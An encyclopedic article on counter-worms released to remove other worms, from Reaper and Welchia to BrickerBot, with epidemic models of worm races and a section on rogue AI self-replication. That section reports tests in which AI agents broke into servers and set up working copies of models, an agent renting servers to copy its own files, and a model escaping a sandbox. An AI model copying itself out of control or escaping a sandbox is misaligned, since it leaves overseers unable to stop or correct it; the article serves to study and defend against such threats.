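# Counter-worms and defensive agents that remove rogue software copies

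## Self-copying software and the programs sent to remove it

A counter-worm is a computer worm released to remove another worm or to close the security hole the other worm uses to spread. Engineers wrote the first counter-worm in the 1970s, on the network that preceded the internet. In 2003 an unknown author released a worm named Welchia against another named Blaster, and police forces have since found ways to make malware (hostile software) uninstall itself from victims' machines. Some writers on AI safety now argue that defensive AI agents could hunt down AI systems that have copied themselves out of human control.

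A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without a user's help. A virus also copies itself, but it needs a carrier, such as a disk or an infected file that somebody passes on. Worms usually get in because a machine is vulnerable, meaning that a flaw in its software lets an outsider run programs on it. A patch is a software change that fixes a known flaw, and the machine stays vulnerable until someone installs it. People who spread malware often want to use the infected machines later. A botnet is a set of infected machines that obey one operator, who sends orders from a computer called the command server.

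### Creeper and Reaper

Creeper was a program on the ARPANET, the network that linked research computers in the United States in the 1970s. Bob Thomas, an engineer at the contractor Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote it in 1971. Popular retellings call Creeper the first computer virus and Reaper, the program that removed it, the first antivirus program. Two sources are better than these retellings. Ray Tomlinson, who wrote Reaper, answered questions about it in November 2014 in OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) gives a shorter account written much nearer the time, but Shoch and Hupp pieced it together from acquaintances and warned that it was probably neither complete nor fully accurate.

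According to Tomlinson, Thomas was working on RSEXEC, a system for moving a program to whichever computer had spare capacity or held the data it needed, and Creeper was a demonstration that such moves worked. Shoch and Hupp write that it would start to print a file, stop, connect to another machine running the same operating system (TENEX), transfer itself there and carry on. It occupied one machine at a time, so it was not strictly a worm until Tomlinson altered it to sometimes copy itself. Even then it could have reached at most 28 machines, the number that ran TENEX. Their operators had agreed to install RSEXEC, and Tomlinson said that Creeper never caused a problem on any of them. In the interview, the famous message, "I'm the Creeper. Catch me if you can", appears only in a question that relies on other websites, and Tomlinson neither confirmed nor denied it.

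Reaper moved through the same network, looked for running copies of Creeper and logged them out. Early in the interview, Tomlinson said he wrote it because a bug might stop a self-copying program from noticing that it had already visited a place, so that it went on copying forever. Later he said he did it purely for the satisfaction. He was speaking more than forty years after the event and had kept no code, so the inconsistency may not mean much. He said the difficulty was knowing when Reaper had finished its job. With 28 machines, it could keep track of where it had been and visit them all, unless part of the network became disconnected. When the interviewer asked whether a modern Reaper could clear today's networks of viruses, Tomlinson said, after what he called 45 seconds' thought, that he didn't think it practical.

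### The worm at Xerox PARC

Shoch and Hupp's worm is an early case of a harmless self-copying program getting out of control. They worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and did little at night except test their own memory. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use the idle machines as one large computer. They first reported on the work in May 1980, in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980).

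Each worm consisted of segments, each running on a separate machine. A segment queried other machines in turn until it found an idle one, then sent it a request to restart over the network and load its program from the segment. This worked only if the machine accepted the request, because the Alto was designed so that nothing outside could seize control of it while it was running. The segments then exchanged status reports, and if one stopped reporting, the others treated it as lost and recruited a replacement. Users tolerated the worms partly because they contained no code that could write to a disk.

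One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running. In the morning they found dozens of machines crashed, and whenever they restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. They guessed that one copy had been corrupted while moving between machines, so that it could still spread but could no longer run. Some of the machines were in locked rooms. As a precaution, they had built into every worm an instruction to stop when it received one special packet (a single message on the network). They sent that packet from a separate control program, and every worm stopped. About 100 crashed machines remained around the building, because nobody could restart a crashed Alto over the network.

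A worm could also grow even if none of its copies had a bug. If somebody disconnected the cable between the segments of a two-segment worm, each segment treated the other as lost and replaced it, so there were two worms when the cable was reconnected. Shoch and Hupp added more checks, including a rule that any segment repeatedly failing to receive reports should treat itself as faulty and shut down. They also wrote a "worm watcher", which monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a set limit. They reported that the worms ran flawlessly after the test period, one of them for over a month.

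The stop packet worked because the people who wrote the worm also wrote the means of stopping it. The author of a hostile worm has no reason to include a switch for others to use, but may well include one for himself, and the police operations against botnets depend on such switches.

### Four jobs, three designs

A program that removes another must reach the machine, recognise its target among everything else running there, remove it, and then stop. Preferably, it also leaves the machine in working order, which the PARC packet did not. Reaper's task was easy in all four respects. RSEXEC gave it legitimate access to every TENEX machine, its author knew Creeper well, logging a copy out was enough to end it, and there were only 28 machines to cover before it could stop.

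A self-spreading counter-worm gets onto machines in the same way as the worm it targets, normally by breaking in through a security hole, and then copies itself onward from each machine it reaches. Its author needs neither a list of infected machines nor their owners' consent, which makes the design attractive but also causes most of its problems. The author is running code on other people's computers, and once the copies are loose, may not know where they are or be able to recall them. Welchia was a counter-worm. The wider term counter-replicator covers any self-copying program meant to remove or crowd out another.

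Someone with authority over the machines, or with court authorization, can instead send a remover to a list of known machines. A company's IT department does this when it pushes a clean-up tool to the office computers, and police did something similar to the Qakbot botnet in 2023. The remover doesn't copy itself, so infected machines that aren't on the list stay infected. Reaper fits here, despite its reputation as the ancestor of all counter-worms. Neither Tomlinson nor Shoch and Hupp mention that it copied itself, and it went to a known set of machines whose operators had agreed to the system that carried it.

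A resident defender, such as antivirus software, never leaves its host. The owner installs it, so access is no problem, and it has no need to stop. Nearly all of the difficulty is in recognition, because it has to judge every program that comes along, and a false alarm can disable a legitimate program the owner relies on. It also does nothing for a neighbouring machine whose owner never installed it. The PARC worm watcher was an intermediate case, since it stayed on its host but could act on worms anywhere on the local network.

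### What a rogue AI copy would be

A rogue AI copy is an instance of an AI system that runs outside the control of anyone entitled to run it. The scenario took its present form in November 2024, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published "The Rogue Replication Threat Model". According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The worry is somewhat older. *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) argued against it a month before METR's post, under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation".

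The obvious way for an AI system to copy itself is to copy its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware, usually graphics processors (GPUs), can run the model without permission. The file is about 119 GB for one of the models that Air and colleagues tested, and probably a terabyte or more for the biggest models. If a developer keeps its weights secret, making a rogue copy would require stealing them. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, which its developer has published, so a copy is rogue only because of where it runs and who, if anyone, controls it.

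A much smaller kind of copy contains no model. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model and carries out the actions the model proposes. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a small set of text files defines how an agent behaves in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that drew wide attention early in 2026, and one of these files sets out the agent's personality and values. *Personality Self-Replicators*, which eggsyntax posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, argues that an agent can therefore copy itself by putting its files on a new server and starting the framework there. The files come to about 50 KB, the rest of the framework is free to download, and the model runs on the servers of a provider that charges for each use. The post credits the idea to RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, which included an "API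 only" variant of the threat.

In the post's harmless example, a user named Alice tells her agent to copy itself, and while she sleeps it rents a server on her account and does so. If Alice then forgets about the copy and it makes others, the files and the way they run stay the same, but nobody is in charge of them any longer. A remover that inspected only the files could not distinguish the two cases.

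The two kinds of copy also have to be stopped in different ways. An agent that rents its model can be stopped without breaking into a machine, because a hosting company can close its server, the model provider can refuse its calls, and a payment firm can block its money. *Personality Self-Replicators* treats these as real but imperfect controls, since an agent can switch to another provider or, as open models improve, to a model that no provider controls. A copy that carries its own weights needs nothing from outside once the transfer is complete, as Air and colleagues point out, so somebody has to find and disable every one. *Personality Self-Replicators* ranks the rented kind as much less dangerous, closer to computer viruses than to an AI takeover, and predicts that it will arrive sooner.

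### How far AI systems can copy themselves in tests

Evaluators at first tested the steps of self-replication separately, or gave the model a head start. In a 2025 experiment summarised by Air and colleagues, an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the experimenters had given it access to the target machine beforehand. Air and colleagues also cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Their own tests, which they ran at Palisade Research and published in May 2026, combined the steps. They told an agent on one machine to break into a deliberately weak web server on another and set up a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, in 81%. OpenAI's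 models went from 0% (GPT-5) to 33% (GPT-5.4). These closed models cannot access their own weights, so they installed an open model instead. The open models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough for a single GPU, succeeded in 33% of runs, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B in 19%. All the percentages from the Palisade tests exclude runs in which the model refused. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, and its success rate over all runs was 7%. In a separate demonstration, the small Qwen model spread from a single prompt through three further servers, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next break-in.

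Each target had one easily exploited flaw and none of the usual defences, and the experimenters supplied both the address and the GPUs. Air and colleagues think that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. But they also note that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median firm takes ten days to detect an intrusion. Models that can replicate do not necessarily try to. The UK institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although in another experiment that Air and colleagues cite, over half of the models tried to replicate when given access to a computing cluster and put under operational pressure. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because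 the two studies they reviewed point in opposite directions. However, their review covers only systems available by mid-2025, before most of the rise that Air and colleagues measured.

Rohlf, a security researcher, argued in October 2024 that such copying was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. A copy needs computing power, and it must either pay for this or break into somebody's machine. Breaking in is hard because an outsider can rarely study a remote system closely enough to find its flaws. He added that worms now spread less easily because owners install patches sooner, defenders neutralise outbreaks as they happen, machines differ more from one another, and criminals and spies who hold a good exploit prefer to use it quietly. Part of his argument is now out of date. It relied on no model having sophisticated real-time exploitation skills, but Air and colleagues cite Anthropic's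 2026 report that its Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted code). Rohlf did think an agent could earn enough from small online jobs to keep paying for its computing, though not enough to train new models. His reasons for the decline of worms still apply to copies that spread by breaking in. They apply much less to an agent that pays for its server and rents its model, because to the hosting company it looks like any other web application that makes calls to a model.

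## Welchia and other worms released to remove worms

On 16 July 2003, Microsoft announced and patched a flaw in Windows' Remote Procedure Call (RPC), a service that lets a program on one computer use a program on another. The flaw let an outsider run any program on an unpatched machine. Working attack code was circulating on a public mailing list by 26 July. The Blaster worm reused that code and began spreading on 11 August, 26 days after the patch came out.

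A monitor on a block of 16 million unused internet addresses recorded the Blaster outbreak. Because the addresses were unused, most traffic to them came from worms and other programs probing at random. In the first few hours, the number of infected machines doubled about every nine minutes, and at the peak the monitor logged roughly 106,000 different sources in 24 hours. The decline began within eight hours. Activity then halved about every 12 hours for four days before levelling off. On 18 August, a manager at the security company Symantec told Naraine (2003), in *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*, that Blaster was spreading at about 15% of its peak rate. Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared the same day, when the outbreak it was meant to cure had largely subsided.

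### How Welchia worked

Soon after Blaster struck, somebody asked on the security mailing list Bugtraq whether a worm could patch the vulnerable machines. One of the first people to reply warned that this would break several laws. Bransfield (2003), in *The Welchia Worm*, quotes both messages and suspects that the question gave Welchia's author the idea, though nobody has shown a connection.

Each copy of Welchia sent out pings, short messages that check whether a computer is present at an address, and attacked the machines that answered. It could get in through the RPC flaw or through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, for which a patch had existed since March. *Nachi to the Rescue?* (Griffith, 2004) lists what it did next. If the machine already had Welchia, the new copy quit. Otherwise it installed itself, stopped Blaster if it was running, and checked the date. If the year was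 2004, it removed itself. If not, it downloaded Microsoft's RPC patch, unless the machine already had it, and began searching for more machines to infect. After a successful update, it restarted the computer so that the patch would take effect, as Symantec explained to Naraine.

Welchia also infected machines that did not have Blaster. Some of these already had the RPC patch, but Welchia could enter through the web server flaw instead. It never patched that flaw, so servers it entered that way remained open to other attackers.

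According to Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* (2003), Welchia, also known as Nachi, installed the patch improperly, which could leave the computer vulnerable and cause trouble when the owner later tried to install the official version. The patch also didn't appear in the computer's normal list of installed updates, so an administrator checking that list would have thought it was missing. Microsoft gave no figure for how often the installation failed.

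Weaver and Ellis (2006) doubt that Welchia's author meant well. In *white worms don't work*, they write that the worm opened a back door (a hidden way in for later use) on the machines it infected, and that it patched them only to keep competitors out. Griffith describes the opening as a listener that newly attacked machines connected back to, which is part of how the worm spread. Both descriptions can be true, since an outsider might abuse such a listener whatever its purpose. But the expiry date is hard to reconcile with Weaver and Ellis's reading, because someone collecting machines for later use has little reason to give them all up after four and a half months.

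### The damage

Most of the harm came from traffic. Blaster searched for targets slowly, using ordinary connection attempts, whereas Welchia flooded the local network with pings. Weaver and Ellis call its scanner faulty and judge it far more disruptive than Blaster. Lewinski (2004) found in *Nachi* that Welchia made up about half of all incoming flows at one internet provider until it expired. The patch also caused congestion. According to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*, many PCs downloading it at once could bring down a company's network.

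The US Navy's intranet is the best documented case. The Navy had kept Blaster out by updating its antivirus software to recognise it, and was still testing Microsoft's patch because earlier patches had caused problems. The antivirus software did not recognise Welchia, which got in on the afternoon of Monday 18 August. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that web service nearly stopped for 50,000 PCs, and that an officer regretted not rolling out the patch two days earlier. Kennedy's *Navy command engages in info warfare campaign* gives a higher number, about two thirds of some 100,000 computers, and reports that clearing the worm took about two days. The two figures may measure different things. Early statements that the Navy had taken the network offline were wrong, a spokeswoman told IT World Canada, and only the unclassified part was affected.

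Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand across the country on 19 August, according to the Associated Press' *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations*. The worm also hit its call centres, but not its flight operations, an airline spokeswoman said in The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters*. A news report posted to NANOG (2003), a mailing list for network operators, said most flights that day were delayed by 25 minutes. It attributed the delays to "viruses" in the plural. The airline was also already short of staff and recovering from the blackout that had shut down its flights the week before, so not every delay can be attributed to Welchia.

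Accounts conflict on whether Welchia infected CLASS, the database the State Department uses to screen visa applicants. CLASS was unavailable from noon to 9 p.m. one day in September, and consular officers could not issue visas until it was back. A spokesperson told Internet News' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* that the worm had been detected in CLASS itself. Mary Swann, a department spokeswoman, denied this in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, saying that Welchia had infected the unclassified office network in Washington and that the department had cut off CLASS purely as a precaution. Her account is more detailed and fits the fact that CLASS came back undamaged the same evening. The US embassy in Seoul told CBS News that the outage was "not a major problem".

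At Oakland University in Michigan, Welchia's flood of pings effectively stopped all network traffic, though *Urgent* (Rowe, 2003) also mentions the effects of a power outage. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported interference with Kentucky's computers for vehicle registration, Medicaid and food stamps. The only systematic cost figure comes from a survey of 19 research universities, which spent an average of $299,579 each over five weeks recovering from Blaster and its variants. Some antivirus companies counted Welchia as a Blaster variant, and the survey gives no separate figure for it.

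### Whether Welchia reduced Blaster

Nobody appears to have measured how much Welchia reduced Blaster. Counting each worm's infected machines from outside was hard because both worms probed the same Windows service. DShield's *Sobig-F and Nachia update*, using data pooled from many firewalls, gave a combined figure of about 150,000 hosts infected with either worm and reported that it was not decreasing. The figure would have stayed level if Welchia was replacing Blaster on infected machines, but also if neither worm was declining.

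*Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions* (Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy, 2007) plots two years of host counts for the two worms and uses the episode to motivate a mathematical model and simulations of one worm removing another. It does not estimate how many machines Welchia cleaned. Any such estimate would have to separate Welchia's effect from the effects of owners patching their machines, antivirus software, and providers blocking the traffic during the same few weeks.

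Blaster was still active in August and September 2004, when the monitor on unused addresses logged more than 200,000 addresses sending its probes, with up to 4,100 on a single day. Some of these were probably the same machine under a new address. But even when the researchers compared groups of neighbouring addresses, 73% of the groups had not been in the original outbreak, so the worm had spread to new hosts as owners cleaned or retired the old ones. Welchia had expired by then and could not have helped a computer that went online unpatched in the spring of 2004.

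The expiry date worked. *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* (Van Dussen, January 2004) estimated that owners had cleaned only 20–30% of the machines infected with Welchia, and that the worm had removed itself from the rest when they restarted after 1 January. Traffic on Lewinski's network had also returned to its earlier levels. Both operators were reporting what they could see from their own networks, but the drop was large and came on schedule.

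### The other cases

Counter-worms were released both before and after Welchia. The Cheese worm of 2001 looked for Linux machines on which a worm called Lion had left a back door, closed the back door, and used each machine to look for others. Fisher (2003), in *Security Experts Decry Good Worm*, also mentions Code Blue, a worm released in 2001 to protect web servers from Code Red. Code Green had the same aim, but Weaver and Ellis list it as written rather than released. They list Anti-Santy as released. Its target, Santy, attacked websites that ran the forum software phpBB in December 2004.

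A second version of Welchia, Welchia.B, appeared in February 2004 and targeted the MyDoom worm. MyDoom tampered with the hosts file, which Windows checks to find the addresses of websites. eWeek's *Next-Generation Nachi Worm Offers Political Message* explains that Welchia.B replaced the file with a blank one, which would also have erased any entries the owner had made.

A decade later, the targets were routers, cameras and video recorders, which often still had their factory passwords. Linux.Wifatch got into such devices, removed known malware, shut off the remote login service it had used and left a message advising the owner to change the password. The security company Symantec estimated in October 2015 that it was on tens of thousands of devices, and its anonymous developers then published most of its code. Hajime appeared in October 2016, soon after Mirai, the botnet of cameras and routers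 that had knocked large websites offline. It blocked the network ports that Mirai used to get in. Kaspersky counted nearly 300,000 Hajime devices in April 2017, while Symantec estimated tens of thousands. Hajime ran only in memory, so restarting a device removed it and left the device unprotected again.

BrickerBot, which the security company Radware described in April 2017, went further and destroyed the devices it broke into. It logged in with factory passwords and overwrote their storage, so they permanently stopped working and could not join a botnet. Its anonymous author claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices, but nobody has confirmed that number. BrickerBot did not copy itself onto the devices it attacked, so it was not strictly a worm.

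Criminals also remove rival malware, for their own benefit. Weaver and Ellis call it standard procedure for attackers to close the hole they came in by, since they don't want to share the compromised machine. Mirai killed competing malware. A more recent example is RondoDox, a botnet that the security firm CloudSEK analysed in late 2025. One of its components kills rival bots and cryptocurrency miners. It then checks the machine about every 45 seconds and kills any program not on its approved list, which is more persistent than Welchia's cleaning but leaves the machine no better off.

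| Program | Target | What it did | Size | Measured effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese (2001) | Lion | Closed Lion's back door, then spread | Unknown | None |
| Code Green (2001) | Code Red | Written to remove back doors and install the patch | Apparently never released | None |
| Welchia (2003) | Blaster | Deleted Blaster, installed the RPC patch, expired in 2004 | About 150,000 hosts, counted together with Blaster | None; Blaster still active a year later |
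| Welchia.B (2004) | MyDoom | Removed MyDoom, blanked the hosts file, fetched a patch | Unknown | None |
| Anti-Santy (2004) | Santy | Tried to fix the forum software | Unknown | None |
| Linux.Wifatch (2014–15) | Malware on routers and cameras | Removed malware, shut off remote login | Tens of thousands | None |
| Hajime (2016–17) | Devices open to Mirai | Blocked Mirai's ways in until the next restart | Tens of thousands to 300,000 | None |
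| BrickerBot (2017) | Devices open to Mirai | Destroyed the device | Ten million, by its author's unconfirmed claim | None |
| RondoDox (2025) | Rival botnets and miners | Killed rivals, kept the machine | Unknown | None |

### Cohen's case for useful viruses

The argument over such programs is older than any of the worms in the table. Fred Cohen, who did the first formal research on computer viruses, described a useful one in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984). It would ask the user's permission, compress a program file to save disk space, and attach itself to the file so that it could spread to others. In *A Case for Benevolent Viruses* (1991), he argued for self-copying programs that do routine maintenance, such as clearing out old files, with built-in limits on their reproduction. He thought that self-copying was an efficient way to get a job done across many machines and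 that designers could control it. Cohen counted any program that copies itself as a virus, whether or not it enters systems without permission.

Vesselin Bontchev, a Bulgarian virus researcher then working at the University of Hamburg, gathered twelve objections to this line of thought in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994). Six are technical. Nobody can control a virus once it is loose, and protective software can't easily tell a good one from a bad one. It wastes computing resources, its bugs spread with it and are hard to recall, it may clash with software its author never tested, and an ordinary program could do the same job without copying itself. Four are ethical or legal. The virus changes other people's data without permission, it may void the owner's right to support from the software's maker, attackers can misuse it, and nobody takes responsibility for the damage.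 The last two are psychological. Users need to trust that they control their own machines, and the word "virus" already means something harmful to them.

Bontchev's paper ends with a model of an acceptable self-copying program, roughly an updater that spreads across a network but enters a machine only if it is invited and can prove where it came from. He concluded that the two camps disagreed mainly because they defined "virus" differently. Cohen's definition included programs that ask permission before copying themselves, which none of the viruses familiar to Bontchev's readers did.

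### The objections and the record

Welchia bears out Bontchev's objections about resources, bugs and compatibility. Its flood of pings did more harm to networks than Blaster's slower search, its patch sometimes failed, and it installed that patch on Navy computers while the Navy was still testing whether it was safe. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) reports that, according to Symantec, the worm could also crash the RPC service on Windows 2000 machines. A defender of good worms could blame careless engineering, since a slower scanner would have avoided most of the network trouble, and Wifatch and Hajime are not known to have caused outages on anything like Welchia's scale. But someone working in secret can't test a worm on the networks it will reach, and can't expect the machines' owners to cooperate in a repair once a faulty copy is out. Even Shoch and Hupp, who were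 running a worm on about 100 machines of a single type in their own building, lost control of it.

The record on control is more mixed. Welchia's author had no evident way to stop it when it began clogging networks in August, but it did stop at its expiry date. That supports Cohen's belief that designers can limit reproduction, although this limit took four and a half months to take effect. Wifatch and Hajime each formed a peer-to-peer network, in which infected devices pass instructions and updates to one another, so their authors kept some control after release. This control was of doubtful benefit to the devices' owners, because whoever could update Hajime could also have added an attack module to 300,000 devices, and the owners had only an anonymous message assuring them that he wouldn't.

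The Navy's antivirus software stopped Blaster but not Welchia. Once security companies could detect Welchia, they told users to remove both worms, which was reasonable because a scanner cannot determine what a worm's author intended. Many internet providers then began to block pings of the size that Welchia used, and DShield warned that at least one legitimate network diagnosis tool sent pings of the same size.

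Misuse is harder to demonstrate, because there is no well documented case of an attacker taking over Welchia's listener or turning Wifatch's published code to hostile ends. BrickerBot does show how little separates disinfecting a device from destroying it. Bontchev's worry about support contracts hardly arises for worms because, unlike viruses, they don't rewrite the programs they find. The closest parallel is Microsoft's warning that Welchia's patch could interfere with Microsoft's own. Nobody seems to have tested the psychological objections by checking whether these worms made people trust their computers less.

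Responsibility is a stronger point, because the universities, the Navy and Air Canada paid for their own clean-up and had nobody to bill. Entering a machine without permission is also a crime in most countries whatever the motive, as Weaver and Ellis point out, so an author who takes responsibility is admitting to a crime.

The most important objection, which Weaver and Ellis argue forcefully, is that a program that doesn't copy itself could do the same job. An organisation that controls its machines can install patch-management software, which updates only the machines on a list and can do so faster than a worm because it doesn't have to search for them. That would have been enough for the Navy, which already had the patch but hadn't sent it out.

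It is less convincing for home computers whose owners don't know that they are infected. In January 2004, Microsoft released a tool that removed Blaster and installed the patch. Millions of people downloaded it, and Microsoft reported that it had cleaned eight million computers. Yet the monitor on unused addresses recorded almost no change in Blaster's activity that month. Microsoft's figure is hard to reconcile with the monitor's daily count of infected sources, which had never exceeded 106,000. If the monitor's counts were accurate, the people who downloaded the tool were mostly not the people spreading the worm. An invited program, including the kind Bontchev proposed, has the same limit, because the owners who never patch are also the least likely to accept one.

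This is the best argument for counter-worms, but Welchia did not solve the problem either, even though it could run without permission. A change to Windows eventually helped. eWeek reported that Microsoft had found Blaster to be almost nonexistent on machines running Service Pack 2, a large update to Windows XP that blocked the worm's main way in.

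## Whether a counter-worm can catch the worm it chases

Blaster was already in decline when Welchia appeared, so the two worms never really raced. To stop an outbreak, a counter-worm would have to start while the hostile worm was still growing. The hostile worm would keep doubling while the counter-worm's author noticed the outbreak, wrote or adapted a worm, and released it. *Model-Based Analysis of Two Fighting Worms* (Tamimi, 2004) is an early mathematical model of such a contest. Most later models use the equations that epidemiologists apply to infectious diseases.

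### The simplest model

Suppose that a large number of machines have the same security hole. At any moment a share s of them is clean but vulnerable, a share i carries the hostile worm, and a share p carries the counter-worm, so s + i + p = 1. Every copy of either worm probes at random, and on average its probes hit b of these machines per hour. The hostile worm can enter only clean machines. The counter-worm can enter clean and infected machines alike, and wherever it gets in, it deletes the hostile worm and closes the hole. This gives two equations:

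di/dt = b·s·i − b·i·p

dp/dt = b·p·(s + i)

In the first equation, b·s·i is the rate at which the hostile worm infects clean machines, and b·i·p is the rate at which it loses machines to the counter-worm. Both worms spread to clean machines, so the clean share shrinks at the rate b·s·(i + p).

The outcome depends on the head-start ratio r, which is the number of machines that the hostile worm holds divided by the number of counter-worm copies, at the moment of release. Relative to its current size, the hostile worm grows at the rate b·(s − p) and the counter-worm at the rate b·(s + i). The ratio i/p therefore changes at the relative rate b·(s − p) − b·(s + i), which comes to −b·(i + p). The clean share s shrinks at exactly the same relative rate. Since i/p and s shrink in step, one is always the same multiple of the other. If both worms are still rare at release, s starts close to 1 and i/p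 starts at r, so

i/p = r·s

The speed b has dropped out. Two faster worms would run the same race in less time, with the same result.

The hostile worm stops growing when s = p, because from then on it loses machines faster than it gains them. At that point i = r·s², and since the three shares sum to 1, r·s² + 2s = 1. Solving for s and then for i gives

peak infected share = (√(1 + r) − 1) ÷ (√(1 + r) + 1)

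This example is calculated from the model and does not come from a published study. A hostile worm starts on one machine and doubles every hour. Seven hours later, when it holds 128 machines, somebody releases a counter-worm. If the counter-worm starts as a single copy, r is 128 and the hostile worm peaks at 84% of the machines. If it starts as 128 copies, r is 1 and the peak is 17%. The hostile worm eventually disappears in both cases, but against a single copy it holds more than half the machines for about seven hours, long enough to steal data or launch an attack.

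The peak also understates how many machines the hostile worm infects, since it gains some while losing others. The total share it infects is 1 − ln(1 + r)/r, which is 96% when the counter-worm starts from a single copy and 31% when it starts from 128. No vulnerable machine escapes both worms, because s falls to zero whatever r is. Even in the better case, 69% of the owners have the counter-worm break into a machine that the hostile worm never infected.

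A counter-worm's author could easily rent 128 servers to launch from, but each further hour of delay doubles the number needed, bringing it to about 33,000 by hour 15. Blaster at first doubled about every nine minutes, and at that speed each hour of delay multiplies r by about 100. The same arithmetic would apply to a rogue AI copy that spreads by breaking into computers.

Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004), in *WORM vs. WORM*, proposed saving time by converting the hostile worm into an "anti-worm" that disinfects machines infected by the original. The converted worm keeps part of the original's method of attack, so it finds the same machines in the same way. This matches the simple model, in which both worms have the same b. They tested the method in simulations of Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, which had overloaded networks in January 2003. Conversion shortens the time needed to write a counter-worm,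 but its author still has to notice the outbreak and capture a copy of the hostile worm first.

### When the hostile worm closes the hole

The model so far favors the counter-worm because it assumes that an infected machine stays open to attack. Many attackers close the hole they used to get in, and some worms shut out others unintentionally. Weaver and Ellis cite Slammer, Witty and Blaster on Windows 2000. In these cases, the attack never returned control to the program it had broken into, so a second worm could not get in the same way.

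If the counter-worm can't enter infected machines, both worms compete only for clean ones. The equations become di/dt = b·s·i and dp/dt = b·s·p. Both worms now grow at the same relative rate, so the ratio between them never changes. When the clean machines run out, the hostile worm keeps a share of

r ÷ (1 + r)

In the example, this is 99% if the counter-worm starts with one copy and 50% if it starts with 128. The infection now lasts at least until the owners act.

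The table gives results for both versions of the model at several head-start ratios. Like the example, it is arithmetic on the formulas.

| Head-start ratio | Delay if the counter-worm starts as one copy | Peak infected share, hole left open | Share infected at some time, hole left open | Final infected share, hole closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 17% | 31% | 50% |
| 8 | 3 doublings | 50% | 73% | 89% |
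| 30 | About 5 doublings | 70% | 89% | 97% |
| 128 | 7 doublings | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| 1,024 | 10 doublings | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |

A counter-worm could make up for a late start by spreading faster. Suppose there are 300,000 vulnerable machines, the hostile worm closes the hole on each machine it infects, and the counter-worm starts with one copy when the hostile worm has 128. The counter-worm would have to spread about 1.7 times as fast to end up with half the machines. With fewer vulnerable machines, it would need a larger speed advantage because the clean ones would run out sooner.

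### Models of phones and predators

In *On the Performance Evaluation of Encounter-based Worm Interactions Based on Node Characteristics*, Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy (2007) apply the equations of the first model above to a crowd of phones that pass worms to one another by Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. They call the hostile worm the prey and the counter-worm the predator, and simulate 1,000 phones at least 1,000 times for each starting ratio of predator to prey. The peak and total number of infections both fall steeply as the predator starts with more copies. To stop the prey from growing at all, the predator must start with as many copies as there are clean phones. They call this condition trivial because a defender who could meet it would have little need for a worm.

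In runs where phones were switched off part of the time, the outbreak took longer but infected the same share, as one would expect from a formula without b. Making some phones immune before the outbreak, as ordinary patching does, helped much more. These phones could not catch the prey but still passed on the predator. *Encounter-based worms* (2007), the longer paper, reports that raising the immune share from 20% to 80% cut total infections by nearly nine times as much as an equal rise in the share of phones that pass worms on.

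All these equations assume uniform mixing, where every machine is equally likely to meet every other, and this is a weak point. When Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy replaced this assumption with records of real encounters between mobile devices, the trends were the same but the effects differed drastically in size. In those records, people met in bursts and within groups. The percentages in the table are therefore better for comparing one head start with another than for predicting a particular outbreak.

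### What restraint costs

A counter-worm might enter only infected machines and leave clean ones alone, a design Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy call a conservative predator. When the hostile worm is rare, a conservative predator finds few machines it can enter, so it barely grows while the hostile worm spreads at full speed. If each worm starts with 128 copies among 300,000 machines, the equations give a peak of 96% of machines infected, compared with 17% for a counter-worm that also enters clean machines. In Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy's simulations, where the predator usually started with more copies than the hostile worm, the conservative kind allowed at least ten times as many infections but took only about twice as long to clear them.

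Another form of restraint is to ask the owner first. *Ethics in rotten apples* (Bonacina, Echegoyen and colleagues, 2023) models this for internet-connected household devices. Its white worm enters a device, tells the owner to update the device, and lies dormant. If the owner installs the update, the worm deletes itself. If the owner takes too long, the worm wakes up, spreads to other devices for a while, installs the update and deletes itself. The key quantity is the rate at which dormant worms wake up divided by the rate at which owners respond.

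When every device could reach every other, the white worm destroyed the botnet for a wide range of values of this ratio. It did worse on a network where a few devices had many connections and most had few. Over 20% of those devices were still infected after the white worm had gone, even when it woke up very quickly. If owners responded slowly, the hostile worm could hold almost the whole network for a time. The paper concludes that somebody has to act very quickly, so a white worm can't remain polite for long.

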